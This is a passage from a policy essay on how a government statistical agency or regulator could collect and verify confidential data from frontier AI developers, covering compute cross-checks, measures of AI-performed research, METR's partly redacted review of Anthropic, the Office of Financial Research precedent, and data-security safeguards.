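Now suppose the developer reports only 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just below a legal threshold. Dividing that by the cloud provider's 216 million chip-hours gives an average speed of less than 12% of the chips' peak. Few companies would rent 100,000 expensive chips and use them so inefficiently, so the agency would have a good reason to ask about the figure.

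The developer might reply that the run lasted only part of the 90 days and that the chips served customers for the rest. In that case, its answer on compute by use should show about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for serving customers, which the agency could compare with the number of requests the developer had handled. A developer that gave one false figure would have to invent others to match, much as a refinery that hid some of its crude would upset EIA's supply balance.

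Smaller errors would go undetected. If utilization on large runs usually falls between 30% and 50%, the same chip-hours could produce from 2.3 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer in this example could leave out a quarter of its compute without reporting anything unusual. An omission of that size may be acceptable in a national total, but it is a problem if the true figure is close to a legal threshold.

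Electricity use is the weakest of the three checks on a developer's figure, because it doesn't show whether chips were training models or serving customers. It can still show that chips were running when their owner reported them idle, since idle chips draw much less power. The agency would need quarterly or monthly readings from the largest sites to detect this, rather than the annual figure planned for Form EIA-872.

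The checks also assume that the respondents are separate companies. Google designs AI chips, owns data centers, runs a cloud business and trains its own models, so it would supply nearly all the figures for its own runs. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't be able to avoid oversight by treating its use of chips as an internal matter. A survey could require Google's cloud business to report chip time used by its own AI lab as if the lab were a customer. But both sets of figures would still come from Google, so the agency would have to rely more on the electric utility, the chip manufacturers, and inspections of the underlying records.

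### AI's share of research work

The hardest item to define is how much of a developer's research is now done by AI. If AI does most of the building of its successors, models may improve faster than officials can update safety rules, and the developer's own staff may understand less of what goes into the models. The answer would help officials decide how often to revise the rules and judge whether human review is keeping up.

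In September 2026, shortly after its chief executive called for a slower pace of AI development, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It gives figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. The figure that attracted attention was that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

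The reported share depends on what "leads" means. A researcher might choose a question and leave Claude to design and run the experiments, or Claude might propose ten questions from which the researcher picks one. Two honest companies could classify these cases differently and report very different shares. A developer could also choose a broad definition to impress investors, or a narrow one if it expected new regulation.

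Counting output avoids some of this judgment but can be just as misleading. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, since an engineer can now produce a lot of code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing.

Asking staff is no easier. In a survey of people who use AI tools at work, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked separately about speed and value. Someone who uses AI to finish a dozen minor tasks may work much faster without producing much more that their employer wants. METR (2026) also reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued in February and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticized the survey's sample size and the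 coarseness and framing of its questions.

ARI's suggestion is better suited to an official form. Developers would report the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category of research, and the share of AI outputs that a person examines. An auditor can check both against computer logs. Developers could also estimate how many researchers the AI was replacing, but only as a supplement. Compute is an imperfect measure, because an AI agent can make an important decision with very little of it and waste a lot on a trivial one. It would still be harder to manipulate than an opinion about who was leading. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

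### What Anthropic kept out of a public assessment

A review in the autumn of 2026 gave some idea of what developers would be reluctant to put on such a form. Anthropic invited METR to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than 11 weeks on the work, held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

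METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was far from certain, and wrote that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could see the conclusions but little of the support for them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even making this list was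 difficult, because clearly describing some of the redacted evidence would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

Anthropic's reason is credible, because a rival that learned which techniques had produced the largest gains could copy them without repeating the research. But the same secrecy also hid uncertainty about a number that mattered to the public. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report stating that AI was making its research faster, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

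The difference between 1.97 and two is trivial as a measurement, but an official who read only the public version would have been more confident than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

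Anthropic deserves some credit here, since outsiders know about the discrepancy only because it gave METR access. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that information about AI and its risks has come mainly from the companies. A compulsory survey would not depend on companies granting access, and every developer would get the same questions.

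The agency would do well to ask for amounts rather than methods. It can learn how much compute went into reinforcement learning without learning how the developer designed the tasks, which a rival would most like to know. This would leave out some of what METR found useful, and numbers alone might not be enough. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. A statistician with a quarterly form would have a harder time than they did, since they had 11 weeks and access to the staff who had produced the data.

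Even so, a few plain amounts could help to settle real disagreements. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. He uses a simple model of how research works:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the labor and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by about 46%. If the developer also doubles its research compute, the pace of progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for researchers who become more productive, and that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half once he accounts for this.

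Tadepalli concludes that the result favors rules restricting research compute. The exponents are assumptions, although he says his main result does not depend on them. One company's experience also may not apply to other developers. A proper test would require figures for research compute and AI's share of the work from every large developer, covering the same quarters and using the same definitions.

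## Whether confidential statistics can serve safety oversight

Functional separation may encourage companies to answer candidly, but it also stops a statistical agency from warning anyone about a company. A survey of frontier developers would sometimes reveal facts that a safety official urgently wanted, and the agency would not be allowed to share them.

### One unreported training run

No American law in force requires a developer to notify the government before a large training run, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced would not change that. Suppose Congress has passed a law requiring developers to notify a safety regulator before starting any run above 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer's quarterly survey return then lists a run that has already used 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the regulator has heard nothing about it.

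There may be an innocent explanation, such as the developer counting each stage of the run separately or a clerk typing the wrong exponent. Or the developer may have wanted to avoid questions that would delay the run. The government's options depend on who received the return.

| Action | Statistical agency alone | Regulator alone | Two bodies, with separate forms and a legal wall |
|---|---|---|---|
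| Ask the developer to confirm the figure | Yes | Yes | The agency can |
| Tell safety officials about the run | Only with the developer's consent | They already have the return | Only with the developer's consent |
| Inspect safety measures | No | Yes | The regulator can, under its own powers |
| Fine the developer for giving no notice | No | Yes | The regulator can, if it learns of the run some other way |
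| Halt the run | No | If the law allows it | The regulator can, on the same two conditions |

The best argument for a purely statistical agency is that a developer might have left the run out of its return, or recorded the compute as serving customers, if it had expected a regulator to read the return. The regulator therefore loses less than it seems to, because the government would not otherwise have some of the information the agency can't share.

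The objection is that officials would hold evidence of a possible danger and do nothing about it. Staff who passed the return to the regulator could be committing a felony under CIPSEA. If the model later caused a disaster, Congress would learn that a government office had known about the run and might well suspend the promise of confidentiality for every developer, as it did for the census in 1942.

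Defenders can reply that a survey is too slow to serve as a warning anyway. If returns are due a month after the quarter ends, the agency doesn't learn of a run that starts on 1 January until the end of April, when a 90-day run would already have finished. The agency can also help without identifying anyone, for example by printing the duty to notify on every form, or by publishing totals that help Congress judge whether the threshold is in the right place. That reply is fair if the figures are for setting policy, but it does nothing about this particular run, so a statistical agency should not be the only body watching developers.

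A regulator could act on the return the day it arrived. It could question or fine the developer, inspect its safety measures and perhaps stop the run. Such powers can come with limits. Under ARI's blueprint, for example, an emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

Developers would know all this when they filled in the form, and might answer less candidly as a result. Supporters of a regulator can answer that penalties and cross-checks would keep developers honest, and for some facts they are probably right. A developer can't easily hide a run on 100,000 rented chips if the cloud provider also has to report the rental. But nobody outside the company can easily check how much of its research is done by AI, or how large a run it hopes to start next year. Confidentiality matters most for questions like these, where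 the government depends on the developer's candor.

This suggests dividing the work between two bodies. The regulator would use its form to collect a few facts that it can verify and may need to act on, such as the existence of very large runs. The statistical agency would collect the rest on a separate form that the regulator would never see. Foreign buyers of American companies already report under a similar arrangement.

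The wall between the agency and the regulator has an obvious drawback in this example, because the agency knows about the run and the regulator does not. The agency could not even announce that one run was missing from the regulator's records, since the regulator could then question all five developers and find the right one within days. Developers would also have to fill in two forms, and differences in definitions would produce figures that didn't match even when developers reported honestly.

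The main reply is that this situation should be uncommon. A developer hiding a run from the regulator would be unlikely to report it to the statistical agency, so most mismatches would probably come from mistakes. The regulator could find many of those through its own reports from cloud providers. It could also safely share its notifications with the agency to improve the statistics. All of this assumes that the regulator has enough staff and legal power to find large runs itself. If it doesn't, having both bodies would leave the public no safer than having a statistical agency alone.

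### Evidence that confidentiality improves answers

The case for the wall depends on companies answering more candidly behind it, and the experimental evidence for this is modest. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a 1995 meta-analysis of experiments by Eleanor Singer and colleagues, found no support for the general idea that stronger assurances improve survey response. Assurances did help when the questions were sensitive. This effect was small but statistically significant, and it held up after controlling for other variables.

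In a census experiment, Dillman, Singer and Clark varied the messages in mailings to 30,000 households. Changing the confidentiality assurance made no significant difference to how many households returned the form. Telling people that the law required an answer did, even when the message appeared only on the envelope. Because the experiment compared two assurances, it doesn't show what would have happened with no assurance at all.

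People who return a form may also not fill it in truthfully. In another experiment, Singer found that people who were promised absolute confidentiality skipped fewer of the questions that respondents were most likely to leave blank. But neither the promise nor the other two features she varied had large or consistent effects on the quality of the answers. Some early studies found that privacy assurances made people less willing to take part, perhaps because a long assurance suggests there is something to worry about.

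Most of this research concerns households, which limits what we can infer from it about AI developers. A householder may barely read the promise, while a developer's lawyers would read the statute behind it and look for exceptions. The developer also has far more to lose. For both reasons, a promise would probably matter more to a company, but the company's answers would not necessarily be more accurate.

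Evidence from energy and census surveys of businesses doesn't settle the question either. EIA's high response rates for its petroleum forms show only that companies reply when the law requires it, and Edwin Goldfield was recalling events from decades earlier when he said that companies answered confidential census forms more honestly.

Aviation offers a closer, though imperfect, parallel. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began asking pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes and near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Pilots and others have since filed about two million reports. This separation from enforcement does not fully explain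 that number, because filing promptly can also spare them a penalty for an unintentional violation.

The exceptions for accidents and crimes have not stopped people from reporting. Congress could copy them by letting an AI agency warn the regulator of an imminent threat to life, as long as the agency stated this exception clearly on the form. The unreported run would rarely qualify, because a compute figure doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. An exception broad enough to include every large unreported run would cover much of what developers most want protected.

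### The Office of Financial Research

The Treasury Department's Office of Financial Research (OFR) already collects confidential company data for regulators. Congress created it in 2010 because officials had learned from the financial crisis how little they knew about finance outside ordinary banks, according to Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* The OFR serves the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary that watches for risks to the whole financial system.

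OFR does not practice functional separation. Under the U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office* and the section that follows it, OFR can require reports from a financial company to assess whether the company threatens the country's financial stability. It gives the data to regulators "as necessary to support their regulatory responsibilities". Its director can also subpoena data, after finding in writing that OFR needs the data and has coordinated with the company's main regulator. A court can enforce the subpoena.

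OFR started slowly. In December 2013, Carrier Management (2013) reported that other regulators were hesitant to share data with it and that many people had panned its first formal study, on asset managers.

Its main achievement has been in the market for repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a firm sells a security for cash and agrees to buy it back soon afterward at a slightly higher price, so it works like a short-term loan. In 2019 OFR began collecting data on repos that pass through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses these data to help calculate a major benchmark interest rate. But regulators still did not regularly receive data on individual repos that firms arranged directly with each other.

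The failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 showed why it matters to combine figures from different firms. The fund had repo deals with 75 counterparties, many of which reportedly did not know how much it owed in total. Someone with figures from all of them could have added up the debt. A developer that rented chips from several cloud providers would present a similar problem, since each provider would see only part of the developer's compute.

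The Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024) requires daily reports from firms with more than $10 billion in these direct repo borrowings and guarantees. OFR expected about 40 firms to account for over 90% of the volume. Reporting began in December 2024, eight years after the council first called for a permanent repo collection. OFR says the new data let regulators see more than $5 trillion of repo, on top of the $7 trillion they could already see. Its researchers have since used the data to estimate the size of the whole market and warn about how trouble could spread between banks and other firms.

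Having few respondents is less of a problem for OFR than for EIA. OFR expected another agency's rule on clearing to reduce the number of reporting firms to between 6 and 15 but still thought the collection worthwhile. It publishes only anonymized, aggregated or otherwise masked data, but regulators can use the detailed data. An AI body that worked this way would remain useful even if it could not safely publish any totals.

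However, a firm would find it hard to hide a repo from OFR, because the other party has its own records. OFR's success with repo therefore supports giving regulators the facts they can check, but it doesn't show that AI developers would be equally frank with such a body about their research.

OFR's director has strong legal protection on paper. The U.S. Code's *Office of Financial Research established* provides for a six-year term and gives the director "sole discretion" over how to carry out the job. Other officials may not require the director to submit congressional testimony for review beforehand. Fees on large financial companies pay for the office, so it doesn't depend on Congress for money each year. But the director must consult the Treasury secretary when setting the budget and the number of staff.

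These protections have achieved little in practice. The first director, Richard Berner, resigned in November 2017, about a year before his term ended, and Treasury's chief risk officer became acting director while keeping his other job, according to American Banker's *Pink slips coming for major portion of Dodd-Frank agency staff*. Treasury had already proposed absorbing the office and setting its budget. OFR's workforce fell from 210 to 152 in fiscal year 2018, and the office cut another 40 positions soon afterward. It has had no Senate-confirmed director since 2022.

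The office grew again under President Biden and had 205 employees in January 2025. By the end of September it had 109, as Kutler (2026) reports in *U.S. Treasury’s Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to eliminate most or all of the office through a budget bill, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the bill could not include the provision. More than 50 former officials and academics, including two former chairs of the Federal Reserve, defended the office.

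The administration then continued the cuts without Congress. In March 2026 OFR told staff that it would make more layoffs, most of them by mid-May, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* planned for the equivalent of 72 full-time employees, ten of them in its data center. It put spending at $62 million in fiscal year 2027, down from $100.5 million in 2025. OFR has also closed a platform it built for regulators to analyze data together.

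Because the financial industry pays for OFR, these cuts do not reduce the federal deficit. They also show that separate funding does not protect an agency if its parent department still controls how much it spends. Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill in January 2026 to set minimum budget and staffing levels for OFR. A new AI agency would need similar minimums from the start.

### Reporting to officials who can act

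*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending safety information directly to officials who can respond to it. Those officials could request further tests, consult experts on biology or cybersecurity, or recommend changes to the rules. Kolt worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, which would be one of the companies reporting.

Only governments would receive the most commercially sensitive information, including the compute, data and training techniques for current and upcoming runs. Developers would share test results, safety incidents and details of their safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well as governments. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any, which would prevent it from learning from its rivals' mistakes without disclosing its own.

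Kolt and colleagues want the government body that receives these reports to have good information security, technical competence, independence and "governance capacity", which means the resources and legal authority to respond. EIA has no such authority over companies, so it would be a poor recipient even if it hired excellent AI researchers.

The paper acknowledges that developers have reason to be reluctant, since reports could expose their trade secrets, damage their reputations or give others grounds to sue them. A legal duty to disclose test results might also discourage some developers from testing thoroughly. That could be worse than concealment, because nobody would know what the model could do.

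Their main legal remedy is a safe harbor, a rule that protects a developer from liability arising from what it reports. EIA's stronger promise prevents officials from using a return against the company at all. Under a safe harbor, officials could still act if a developer's report of a large run worried them, so it is probably better for safety purposes than EIA's promise.

Developers might find it less attractive. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour per chip, stopping a run on 100,000 rented chips for 60 days would waste $288 million. A developer could fear that delay more than any fine, and a safe harbor would not prevent the delay. Kolt and colleagues would therefore combine safe harbors with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, with independent auditors helping to detect it. The approach should work best for facts that an auditor can find in the company's records. It is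 less convincing for plans and judgments, where a developer can be evasive without saying anything false.

### Keeping developers' secrets in one place

Foreign spies who want every frontier developer's secrets now have to break into several companies. Their job would be easier if a single government body held all those secrets. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a body with early access to every frontier lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Vinh Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency.

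A statistical agency would not need access to the models, so it would be a less attractive target, but its files would still be worth stealing. The reports that Kolt and colleagues propose would reveal more, including which data centers a developer used for training and how it protected its systems.

Financial agencies have recently had trouble keeping information safe. In November 2026 the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports on suspicious transactions took systems offline after a hack and did not disclose what the attackers might have seen, according to *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta 2026). *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information* (Campbell 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve's inspector general found in July 2026 that the Fed had failed to keep critical economic information from "foreign adversaries".

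OFR has a better security record. When it was starting up, Republican lawmakers warned that it could be a prime target for hackers, according to Finextra's *Republicans raise hacking fears over new Treasury financial data office*. Kutler reports that, as of April 2026, it had never had a data breach. But its budget plan cut its technology staff from 68 to 22, which may make that record harder to maintain.

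The simplest safeguard is to collect less, for example by asking for amounts of compute but not training methods. The agency could delete detailed returns once it had checked them and produced the statistics, but it could not then recalculate old figures under new definitions. It could also leave the most sensitive records with the developers and send staff to inspect them. Replacing company names with codes would help much less, because with five developers a thief could guess most of the names from the figures.

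For what remains, the agency could use computers with no internet connection, give each employee only the files their work requires, and record every time someone opens one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify. The agency could also adopt a rule from OFR's statute, which generally bars employees who have seen confidential company data from working for or advising a financial company for a year afterward. A year might be too short in AI if the employee had seen plans for a model still in training.

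With cryptography, a statistical agency can calculate a total without collecting the individual figures. Each developer splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to the true number, and sends one piece to each of three servers run by separate institutions. Each server adds up the pieces it receives, and the three sums together give the total. For example, if three developers used 60, 34 and 6 units of compute, the servers' sums would add up to 100.

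| Developer's true figure | Piece for server A | Piece for server B | Piece for server C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 90 | −55 |
| 34 | 10 | −20 | 44 |
| 6 | −15 | 8 | 13 |
| Total: 100 | 20 | 78 | 2 |

If the pieces are drawn from a large enough range, a thief who broke into one or two of the servers would learn nothing about any developer's figure. Researchers at Boston University have used this kind of method to calculate pay gaps from employers' payroll data without seeing any single employer's numbers.

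The method protects the inputs but not the published total, so a competitor could still subtract its own figure from the 100 units. The method also makes mistakes much harder to catch. When Dominion sent EIA the wrong file in 2004, EIA could find the error by looking at Dominion's return. If a developer uploaded last year's figures to these servers, the agency would see an odd total and have no return to check.
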